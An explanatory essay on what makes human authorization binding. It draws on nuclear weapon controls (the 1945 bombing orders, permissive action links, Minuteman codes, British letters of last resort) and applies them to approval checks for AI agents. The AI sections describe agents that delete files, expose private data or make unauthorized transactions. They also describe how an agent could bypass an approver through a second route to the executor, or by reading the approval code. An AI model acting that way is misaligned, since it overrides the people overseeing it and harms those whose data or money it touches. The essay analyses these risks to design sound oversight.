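# Human authorization that binds: lessons from nuclear weapon controls for high-stakes AI decisions

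## What separates a binding human check from a formality?

Human authorization means making a consequential action wait for a person's decision. Governments apply it to nuclear weapons, banks to large payments, and software companies increasingly to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. These arrangements look alike from the outside because in each one somebody proposes an action, somebody approves it, and a record shows the approval. But in some of them the action cannot go ahead until the person agrees, while in others it would have gone ahead whatever the person thought.

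### The atomic bombs of 1945

The first use of nuclear weapons included both a binding check and a formality, sixteen days apart. On 25 July 1945 General Thomas Handy, the US Army's acting Chief of Staff, sent the order to bomb Japan to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army's strategic air forces. *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) ordered him to drop the first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop more "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Handy cited the approval of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and George Marshall, the Chief of Staff. He mentioned the President only once, to say that only Stimson and the President could release news about the weapon.

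President Harry Truman knew that a bomb was coming and could have stopped it, but he did not issue the order and did not need to. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle traces the draft order from General Leslie Groves, who directed the project that built the bomb, through Handy and Marshall to Stimson, and finds no sign of Truman's involvement. On 31 July Stimson wrote to Truman that he had learned only the day before that the bomb might be dropped as early as 1 August. After Hiroshima, the message to Truman at sea reported that Spaatz had orders to continue "as planned unless otherwise instructed". Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

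Not everyone reads the record this way. Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision was his, and the US Department of Energy, in *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*, credits him with "the ultimate authorization". The historian Alex Wellerstein has come to see a smaller role for Truman. Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, held that Truman saw the order and could have vetoed it, although it did not require his approval. In Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), Wellerstein said that he had found no contemporary evidence that Truman even saw it. He also argues that Truman had no warning of the second bomb, which destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If Truman could have stopped the operation, he bears responsibility for not doing so, but the documents indicate that it could proceed without his approval.

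On 10 August Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next bomb would be ready about a week early, for use in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied by hand that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President", in a note reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. This was the first statement of what became the President's sole authority over nuclear use. That day Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. A third bomb could now be dropped only if the President approved it, whereas under the July arrangements the bombing would go ahead unless he intervened.

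A *binding authorization* is a human decision that supplies something the system lacks and cannot get any other way, so nobody can carry out the action without it. A *ratification* is a recorded approval of an action that would have happened anyway.

Even Marshall's note did not meet this definition. It changed the rule, and soldiers mostly obey rules, but no device enforced it. Nuclear weapons had no locks at the time, as Knight-Boyle points out, and whoever possessed one could set it off. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes *authority*, which is legal or political, from *ability*, which is physical. On 10 August the authority moved up to the President, but the ability stayed where it was. Later arrangements restricted the ability itself. In the first years after the war, according to Wellerstein, a civilian commission kept the nuclear cores and the military kept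 the rest of each weapon. Permissive action links, which are coded locks inside the weapon, followed under President Kennedy.

### Refusal and silence

A human check is binding if the action would not happen when the person refuses or does nothing. Both conditions are necessary, because many systems stop if the person refuses but proceed if the person does nothing.

A software agent at a company might propose to delete ten years of customer records. The agent is the *requester*, the party that proposes an action. The administrator who decides on the proposal is the *approver*. The database software that erases the files is the *executor*. The system may also have an *enforcement point*, a component that blocks the action until it receives a valid authorization.

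Suppose the agent posts a notice that deletion will start at six o'clock unless the administrator objects. An objection would stop it, but the administrator is on a flight and doesn't see the notice, and by seven the records are gone. Now suppose the database can't erase anything without a one-time code from a device the administrator carries. If the administrator is on the same flight, the company loses a few hours but no records. In a third case, the administrator reads the notice in time and clicks "reject". The system logs the click, but the deletion still runs at six because its schedule isn't connected to the log.

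| Arrangement | If the person refuses | If the person does nothing | What a "yes" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means go | No action | Action | Nothing |
| Silence means stop | No action | No action | The missing permission |
| Refusal recorded but ignored | Action | Action | Nothing |

Only the second arrangement is a binding authorization. The first gives the person a useful veto, but their approval is still a ratification. Truman was in this position in July 1945. The third only lets the person record an opinion.

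Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, ground the same distinction in causation. They call an approval requirement a "gate" and a veto window a "switch". With a gate, the process cannot produce an output without the person's contribution. With a switch, the process runs by default, and the person can stop or alter it from outside. Baum and Laux observe that the two are only one level apart on an influential scale of automation, as if they differed only in degree. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. A designer who moves from level 5 to level 6 to save a few minutes therefore replaces a gate with a switch, which is a different kind of control.

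The refusal-or-silence test doesn't require careful review. On their account, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate "however routine". An administrator who enters the code every time without reading the request passes, because withholding the code would have stopped the deletion. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely formal unless the reviewer has evidence to go on, enough time to weigh it, the standing to step in, and some way to change what happens. The test establishes only the last of these, and whether people use that power well is a separate, empirical question.

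The answer also depends on the action. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The third bomb was handled similarly. *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2023) recounts that Groves and Marshall agreed to hold back its shipment until noon on 13 August to give Japan time to surrender. When the deadline came, Groves could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson, and neither he nor Handy felt he had the authority to delay further. So dropping the bomb required the president's approval, but shipping it would go ahead by default. By his own account, Groves exceeded his instructions and kept the material at home. Wellerstein distrusts Groves's later attempts to take credit for halting the bombing, since papers from the time show him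 hurrying the next bomb along.

### What the enforcement point needs

A rule that silence means stop is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. Computer scientists worked out the requirements for such a mechanism while solving a different problem. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried about malicious users who were authorized to log in. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a specialist panel's solution, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

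Such a mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if an attacker can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any program that can run without it becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough that someone can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and tests are complete. Otherwise nobody could establish that the mechanism works correctly in every case, and there would be no basis for certifying the system.

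Anderson applied all three to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with the confinement suspended, so this check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III is counted as the checking mechanism, its roughly 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Nor was it safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it in security exercises. Anderson put little faith in such exercises as evidence of safety, because when a team fails to get in, the system's security is still unknown.

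These requirements carry over to human authorization almost unchanged. A requester can bypass the approver if it has a second route to the executor or can edit the list of approvals. The size requirement, which is the easiest to neglect, favours a simple component that checks a code over an elaborate one that weighs circumstances. The three requirements do not cover identity. Anderson assumed that the system positively identifies every user, and an enforcement point that accepts an impostor's approval provides no protection.

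There is also an engineering argument for denying access by default. E. L. Glaser, who chaired Anderson's panel, had suggested in 1965 that systems should deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. If such a mechanism is faulty, it tends to refuse someone who should have got in, and that person complains. A faulty mechanism that only blocks what is on a list tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use.

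*Separation of privilege* is the principle that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Bank safe-deposit boxes use it, and Roger Needham pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. Once the lock is shut, different people, organizations or programs can hold the two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. This protection depends entirely on keeping the keys apart. If the agent in the example above can read the administrator's one-time code from a shared folder, it holds both keys, and the second key adds no protection.

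### The price of a binding check

Nuclear planners call the tradeoff created by such locks the *always/never dilemma*, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver, who explained it to the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017). A country that relies on deterrence must always be able to use its weapons when its leaders order it, even after a devastating attack. Otherwise, an enemy has reason to strike first. The country must also never have an accidental or unauthorized detonation. Measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. *Predelegation*, which gives subordinates authority in advance to act without a further order, may thwart an enemy's plan for a first strike, but it raises the risk that somebody confused in battle uses a weapon wrongly. Controls that are too tight create the opposite risk, that the arsenal will "fail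 impotent, rather than merely fail safe".

Any binding authorization can block sound actions, because by definition the action can't proceed without the approver's decision. A sleeping approver, a dead telephone line or a lost code is enough to stop it. The approver may also be wrong. As an invented example, suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that the approver catches half of the harmful requests but wrongly refuses one sound request in a hundred. Out of 100,000 requests, the check stops 50 harmful actions and 999 sound ones. It is then worth having only if a harmful action does about twenty times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, even before counting the delay to all the other requests. The check easily meets that standard for erasing a company's records, but not for renaming a file.

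Feaver also warned that the more tightly superiors try to control subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to develop work-arounds, which the superiors may not know about or fully understand. A check that people find unbearable can therefore become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. Feaver saw no single optimal balance, because the right one changes with technology and the strategic situation.

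### Why AI agents raise the question now

A chatbot's mistakes mostly stay on the screen until a person acts on them, but agents act directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists agents that delete files without notice, make private data public and carry out unauthorized financial transactions. The usual safeguard is a prompt that asks the user to approve the next step. But the steps arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and users who get repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

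Some of these prompts would fail the refusal-or-silence test outright. When an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls "notification rather than control". A consent screen at the start of a long task is little better. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rejects it as a form of oversight, arguing that people must be able to withdraw permission mid-task, which requires an enforcement point that can stop an individual operation.

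According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer, so human decisions belong at defined points, which designers should choose by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It would also let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That may be sensible, given the harm wrongful refusals do, but if a veto window replaces approval, an action that used to wait for a person will go ahead when that person is on a flight and cannot object.

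## How did permissive action links make authorization necessary?

By 1960 the United States had equipped its European allies for nuclear war without legally giving them nuclear weapons. General Maxwell Taylor explained in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that the President could not transfer the weapons in peacetime without a treaty or a vote of Congress. So the weapons stayed in American custody on allied bases. The aircraft and pilot might be Belgian or German, but the bomb belonged to the United States and an American soldier guarded it.

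Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw how weak this custody was. In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he recalled bases where four aircraft could leave within five minutes, with bombs loaded and targets assigned. One American with a rifle guarded them. Agnew asked this soldier, who was eighteen or nineteen, what he would do if the pilots got into their aircraft, and whether he would shoot. The pilots needed nothing from the soldier, so he could stop them only by opening fire.

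Agnew was advising members of Congress who toured Europe in November and December 1960. According to an appraisal by the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961), they visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries and called for new ways of arming and disarming the weapons to prevent misuse. Representative Chet Holifield, who led the group, later described its worries at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the congressional body that oversaw nuclear weapons. He said that American custody was only a token and that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons. He feared a "Colonel's Revolt", in which an ally's own officers seized them.

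The State Department office thought that many of the members had found what they hoped to find, and Agnew was recalling events from 45 years earlier. But the White House conceded the main point. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting on 1 May 1962 at which officials said they did not want to publicize the details of custody until new locks had made it more effective.

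The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, saw less need for change. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of notes on declassified documents, describes a 1961 paper in which the Chiefs found the existing arrangements satisfactory. The paper's tone disturbed John Pender, a State Department lawyer, who came away feeling that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the President.

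Agnew proposed putting a lock inside the weapon. He and Donald Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, built a prototype and demonstrated it to the Joint Committee. The prototype malfunctioned, showing a green light when Agnew had planned to announce a red one. He changed his commentary to match and did not tell the committee. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records.

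### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly the locks could go onto the weapons in Europe and what they would cost. Wiesner replied on 29 May 1962, in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), the order Kennedy issued a week later.

Wiesner named four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder to achieve than the one before. It could stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon. It could satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control. It could prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority when tension was high or fighting had begun. Finally, it could make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

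The equipment available in 1962 could achieve only part of this. Existing precautions already gave some protection against a disturbed individual, and Wiesner thought that a lock would make that protection "probably decisive". He expected it to deter, but not necessarily prevent, unauthorized use by troops. He did not think it could fully protect a captured weapon. That would take a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one.

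Wiesner left the legal question to others. Pender had already recognized the year before that a lock might not settle an argument with Congress about who possessed the weapons, because it does not stop anyone from taking one. But a lock would remove the main reason for taking a weapon.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons, recommended an electromechanical lock for aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles. The weapon would not work until the lock received a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this device would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap, and crews would keep a part needed for arming in a self-destructing safe. The plan included no equipment for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that might be stationed far forward. The Commission estimated the cost of five versions of the program.

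| Option | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
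| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. Locking every allied weapon would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money went to weapons held by American forces. The Joint Committee had not expected this. Holifield told the September 1962 session that the committee's members had wanted locks where allies might seize a weapon or saboteurs might reach one. He thought locks on American ships would only cause delay. The administration went ahead, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority for resources.

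A lock makes someone's decision necessary, and whose decision that is depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodial officer standing next to the weapon. In that case the weapon would be as ready for use as before. An allied pilot would need the custodian's cooperation, which was a real improvement on the sentry with the rifle, but the President's approval would be no more necessary than it had been without the lock. If a distant headquarters held the code instead, the custodian could not unlock the weapon either. Taylor wanted this decided early because the designers needed to know where in the chain of command the code would be.

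### What the lock does

The principles behind permissive action links are public, although the designs are secret. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who had spent years collecting open material on the subject, admits in his slides *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that he knows nothing definite about how the devices work inside. He still draws a clear lesson for computer security, which is to find the one path that every use must take and block it.

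A permissive action link, or PAL, makes authorization necessary by interrupting the process that arms the weapon. Without the code, the weapon stays unarmed, whereas an alarm or a rule would depend on the person at the weapon choosing to stop. The lock applies to every attempt and is simple, as Anderson's panel later required of checks in computers. It compares numbers and does not have to judge whether a war has begun or whether an order makes sense. Wiesner relied on that simplicity when people worried that hastily built equipment would make the weapons less reliable.

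The lock is inside the weapon, and designers placed later versions deeper. Guards and fences protect a weapon only while it stays in place, but an internal lock goes with the weapon if someone steals it. Bellovin also infers from published work on weapon safety that the vital secret should not be stored in the device, so that someone who takes it apart cannot learn how to arm it. Under this principle, the code supplies information that the weapon does not contain.

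Designers also limited how many wrong codes someone could enter. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a person guessing at random on a hypothetical lock that allowed five attempts would succeed one time in 2,000. With six digits, the chance falls to one in 200,000. Without a limit, a longer code only makes guessing take longer. On later PALs, too many wrong codes disable the weapon permanently.

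In 1961, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on building an indestructible lock and set out to make the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this would work. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts that the government gave Sandia main responsibility for PALs after Kennedy's order, and that Sandia adapted Livermore's tamper-resistant concept. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory for reassembly. The designers accepted the risk that an honest mistake would disable a weapon because they wanted to keep a thief from getting a working one.

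This achieved much of Wiesner's hardest objective, though exactly how much is uncertain. Bellovin thinks that nobody can bypass the newest type. Agnew said in 2005 that people with enough time and access could eventually get past any such device. He thought a PAL protects best against somebody who grabs a weapon and runs, and that its owners still have to get the weapon back. Public evidence cannot settle the disagreement.

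The locks developed over several generations. Published accounts differ on some details, such as whether the first electromechanical type used four digits or five.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four | In later versions, two people could each hold half of the code |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; crews plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
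| Category B | Four digits | Made for bombs; the code could come from the cockpit, and crews could relock the weapon or change the code |
| Category C | Six digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the weapon |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepted several codes, for unlocking groups of weapons, for training and for disabling a weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar functions to Category D, with a much longer code |

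The group codes introduced with Category D eased one of the generals' main worries, because a headquarters could unlock many weapons with a single message. They also made a leak more dangerous, since one stolen code could unlock all the weapons in a group. New types replaced old ones slowly, and Bellovin reports that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

### The code and the order

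The President does not carry the codes that unlock the weapons, although Agnew liked to call his invention "the president's little black box". Unlocking a weapon and ordering its use are separate acts. The *enabling code* makes the weapon usable, and the *authorization order* is the instruction to a crew to use it, which includes its own codes to prove that it is genuine.

According to Bellovin, the codes on the President's small card identify the President as the source of an order. The briefcase that accompanies the President contains attack messages with authorization codes, while the enabling codes are stored encrypted at air bases. President Carter's card once went to the cleaners, and the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot, but neither mishap gave anyone a code that could unlock a weapon.

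A crew needs the enabling code to make the weapon work and an order to be allowed to use it. Because the two are separate, a crew could have a working weapon without permission to use it, or permission to use a weapon that does not work.

The separation lets leaders prepare for war without committing themselves to it. Taylor told Kennedy that the President could make nuclear weapons available to an American commander in peacetime while withholding the decision to use them. Wiesner had a similar step in mind. If circumstances demanded it, a headquarters could give the combination to the custodian in the field and restore the old state of readiness. But once the custodian has the combination, the lock no longer makes anyone else's approval necessary, and only the rule against acting without an order remains, as in 1945.

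Bombers have a second barrier, a *coded switch* on the aircraft that prevents the crew from releasing or launching a weapon even when the weapon itself is unlocked. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, ground personnel unlocked the PALs before takeoff because the designers had left out the equipment to do so from the cockpit, apparently to save money. The switch still prevented the crew from using the weapons until they received a further code in the air, so the final decision remained binding after the PALs were unlocked. The Air Force had put such controls on its bombers and land-based missiles by 1977, when officials had come to worry about American crews as well as allied ones. How well the controls worked depended on who knew the codes. Bellovin reports that the missiles' launch code was once 00000000, though the Air Force denies this.

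The Navy was even slower to adopt locks. Its submarines carried no foreign crews, faced little risk of capture, and were hard to contact when submerged. A lock would have added less protection there and more risk that a crew could not carry out a valid order. Submarine missiles did not all have a use-control system until about 1997.

### Accidents need a different device

In 1962, ground crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft that had been on alert at an overseas base and found that a safety switch in each had moved to the armed position, though nobody had tried to arm the bombs. Stevens, who supervised Sandia's weapon safety work at the time, recounts that a seven-month investigation traced the fault to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring.

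Accident-safety devices keep loose nuts, fires, crashes and lightning from arming a weapon, whereas a PAL keeps people from arming it without authorization. Modern weapons, for example, have a safety device that opens only to a *unique signal*, a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Bellovin notes that the pattern is not classified. Secrecy would not make an accident any less likely to produce it, but a PAL code has to be secret because a person who learned it could use it.

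Safety devices and use-control devices also have to open at different times. Stevens explains that a safety device should stay closed to arming signals for as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. A use-control device such as a PAL should open as soon as a proper authorization arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia therefore used separate hardware for the two and assigned them to separate research groups.

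The arrangement did not always work with old aircraft. One version of the B61 bomb was to stand on alert in Europe under F-4 fighters, which could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code, which was as late as they could manage. The Air Force decided instead to disable the safety device at loading. The aircraft then stood on peacetime alert without one of the bomb's two protections against accidental detonation. The PAL could not make up for this, because its code stopped unauthorized pilots from using the bomb but did not protect against a short circuit.

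### Why officers accepted the locks

Agnew remembered that officers disliked the locks at first. They took the locks as a sign that the government did not trust them, and they worried that a code might not arrive when they needed it. Officials also hoped that the word "permissive" would make the device sound friendlier. Holifield still called it a "prescribed action link" in 1962, and Bellovin gives the original word as "prohibited".

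Agnew answered the worry about missing codes by telling the officers that crews were not supposed to act without an order anyway, so waiting for a code was no different from waiting for somebody to say "go". Wiesner argued similarly that a headquarters able to send an order could send a number with it.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted that the locks were useful in some places, but he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". If the enemy destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons that did not work. Holifield's group had found evidence for this concern at one base, where officers relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

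Lemnitzer's objection is strongest under predelegation. Agnew and Wiesner assumed that a crew always waits for a message, but Taylor noted that the President could authorize an American commander in advance to release weapons. If the enemy then destroys headquarters, that commander needs no further order but still needs the code. Without it, the lock blocks an action that the President has already approved. The commander could be given the code beforehand, but then the lock would no longer restrain the commander.

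Some officers came to support the locks because they could then station weapons in more places. Agnew remembered one supporter, Air Force Major General John Stevenson, who commanded tactical forces. Stevenson said that without locks he had to keep his weapons under guard in a few places, but with them he could spread his forces out without worrying that somebody would use a weapon without permission. Dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy in a single attack, so the locks helped with both halves of the always/never dilemma. Bellovin says the generals as a group were won over for the same reason, since they could station weapons near the front with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

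The services probably did not all accept the locks at once, since Stevenson is the only officer Agnew named and Lemnitzer still had doubts three months after Kennedy's order. The government also did not wait for the locks before deploying more weapons. At the White House briefing in May 1962, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told the committee that the number of warheads in Europe for allied forces would rise from about 500 to roughly 1,580 by July. When Holifield asked about the locks, Gilpatric said that the warheads would be sent first.

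## How were the nuclear controls delayed, left open or overridden?

Gilpatric told Congress that the warheads would be shipped before their locks. The Air Force began to station the Minuteman, a long-range missile, in American silos in 1962, and even the Secretary of Defense did not know that its crews could open the lock without permission. They had everything they needed to do so until 1977.

### A lock whose code the crews knew

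Two officers in an underground launch centre controlled a group of Minuteman missiles. Before firing, they had to *enable* the missiles, which made them ready to accept a launch command. The lock prevented this step unless a panel in the launch centre showed the right eight digits.

Bruce Blair was one of these officers between 1972 and 1974. He was in charge of ten missiles and had backup responsibility for 40 more, according to the National Park Service. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that in January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, what he remembered about the locks. McNamara said that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential for preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair told him that the Air Force had installed them but that everyone knew the combination, and McNamara asked,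 "Who the hell authorized that?"

In Blair's account, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and long-range missiles, had set the code to eight zeros. As part of their launch checklist, crews had to confirm that nobody had dialled in any other digit by mistake. The command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock delaying a genuine order. In a letter published as Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), Blair wrote that the command feared an attack would destroy the headquarters that had to approve a launch, so it bypassed the codes without telling the Pentagon or the White House. Lemnitzer had raised the same fear with Congress in 1962, but the administration had gone ahead with the locks. If Blair is right, the command then reversed that decision on its own while leaving the locks in place.

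The Air Force denies that the Minuteman launch code was set to eight zeros. After press reports revived the story, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* reported the answer in January 2014, which was that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. That wording doesn't rule out the story. No crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war, so the panels could have been set to zeros for years without anyone using that code to carry out an attack.

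Blair (2015) replied by comparing two editions of the Air Force's technical manual. In the June 1973 edition, the panel's normal setting was eight zeros, and the launch checklist had the crew turn a switch to enable the missiles, with no step for entering a code. By March 1978, the normal setting had changed and the checklist included a step for entering an unlock code. Blair says this was the first mention of such a code in manuals going back to 1962. He also accused the Air Force of showing Congress the newer panel and describing the newer procedure as if crews had followed it throughout the 1970s.

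The manuals, as Blair quotes them, show that zeros were the normal setting. They include no step for changing the zeros during a launch, but that does not quite prove the zeros stayed in place, because crews could in principle have received a code under some other instruction. For evidence that the zeros did stay, Blair relies on his own memory and on the thousands of former crew members who, he says, would confirm it.

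The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, since declassified, describes a programme called Rivet Save. According to the passage Blair quotes, the command would end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. It would also install a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received a code from outside, in the same message as the launch order. Since the code had to be removed from the launch centres, crews must already have had it, whatever its digits were, and headquarters could not stop them by withholding it. Two officers could have unlocked their missiles without a message from any headquarters. They were held back by the rule against acting without an order and by the need to act together.

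The Strategic Air Command made the change so that one of the two officers on a Minuteman crew could sleep during a shift. It wanted fewer crews, to save money, and allowed naps because the remaining officers would be on duty more often. But the two officers were supposed to watch each other, so the command removed the code from the room before it relaxed the rule. Blair's 2004 essay gives the impression that his own pressure led to the change. He recalls lobbying the Air Force after he left in 1974 and publishing an article with Garry Brewer in 1977 on how terrorists might exploit the missiles, then notes that the Air Force activated the locks that year. His pressure may have helped, but the official history attributes the change to the decision to let officers sleep.

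After Rivet Save, the 1977 reform, the crew needed something that only a higher headquarters could send. The President still did not have to supply it, and only rules and procedures bound the commanders to him. Blair explained in a letter in Arms Control Wonk that the military holds all the codes that authenticate launch orders and unlock the missiles. It spreads them among many commanders so that an attack on the top headquarters cannot prevent a launch. The President's own codes, he wrote, are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to make the missiles physically ready.

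### Locks that came late or not at all

Under Kennedy's plan of June 1962, the last locks were due by August 1964. The Cuban missile crisis came four months after his decision, when some weapons had locks but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. Kennedy, through the Joint Chiefs, ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the President's explicit permission. Like Agnew's sentry, the commander could protect the President's authority only by destroying something, and only if he acted in time.

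The gap remained a decade after the locks were due. In 1974 fighting broke out between two NATO allies, presumably Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that year. According to a memoir by Thomas Reed, who later ran the Air Force, the Secretary of Defense learned during the crisis that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no permissive action links. Some commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. This was close to the "Colonel's Revolt" that Holifield had feared. The Pentagon took another two years to finish installing the locks. Some of the unlocked weapons may have reached Europe after Kennedy's order, which would explain part of the shortfall but not why nobody had told the Secretary.

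As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had the mechanical locks introduced as a stopgap in 1962. These locks required a code but lacked the later types' defences against guessing and tampering.

American submarines went longest without a coded control. Until they had one, a crew that lost contact with the national leadership could still physically fire its missiles. Knight-Boyle says this ended in 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded device to its Trident submarines. However, her source is a Pentagon report from February 1995, when 1997 was still a target, so the work may have finished somewhat earlier or later.

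Britain relied on even less hardware. In November 2007 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that until 1998 the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs could be armed with a small metal key like a bicycle-lock key. Smith (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a historian's account of the programme, worried about what would have happened if such a bomb had fallen into the wrong hands. Such a key is better than nothing, because somebody has to have it, but it gives control to whoever is at the bomb with the key. Wiesner had said roughly the same about a code held by the custodian.

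Britain's remaining nuclear weapons are on submarines and have no permissive action links either, but this omission is deliberate. Gower, who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains why in *United Kingdom* (2019). Only the Prime Minister, or a deputy appointed in a crisis, can order a launch. But Britain is small, and one overwhelming attack could kill everyone with that authority and destroy the means of sending an order. Each new Prime Minister therefore writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, saying what to do if this happens. Nobody else knows what the letter says. A commander may open it only after following a long and demanding procedure to establish that the country has been destroyed.

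A lock that needed a code from London would defeat the purpose of the letter, because nobody would be left there to send the code. Gower therefore infers from the policy that each submarine carries all the information needed to launch. He regards the enemy's uncertainty about what the letter says as the point of the system, since even a completely successful attack might bring retaliation.

By the refusal-or-silence test, the Prime Minister's decision is not technically binding, because the crew does not need a code from the Prime Minister to launch. British procedures make it very hard to forge an order from the Prime Minister, but they do not stop a crew that decides to act without one. Protection against that comes from training, the number of people whose cooperation a launch requires, and the rule itself. Gower argues that a lock would leave Britain open to a threat he considers worse.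 He also notes that the missiles have had no targets assigned since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire, which makes an impulsive launch harder.

### Authority given in advance

Civilian custody of the nuclear cores, the earliest physical restraint on American commanders, had ended by the time Agnew proposed his lock. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), an official history written for the Pentagon, found that the government defended civilian custody rigidly at first, then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as the Soviet threat grew. Once commanders had complete weapons, they lacked only the authority to use them, and President Eisenhower began to give some of them that too.

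At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. Knight-Boyle recounts that the United States then had no efficient way to get an order from the President to the forces and almost no early warning. In April Eisenhower allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain senior commanders order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they could not reach the President or did not have time to. He worked on the drafts himself because he was afraid of giving the commanders too much freedom.

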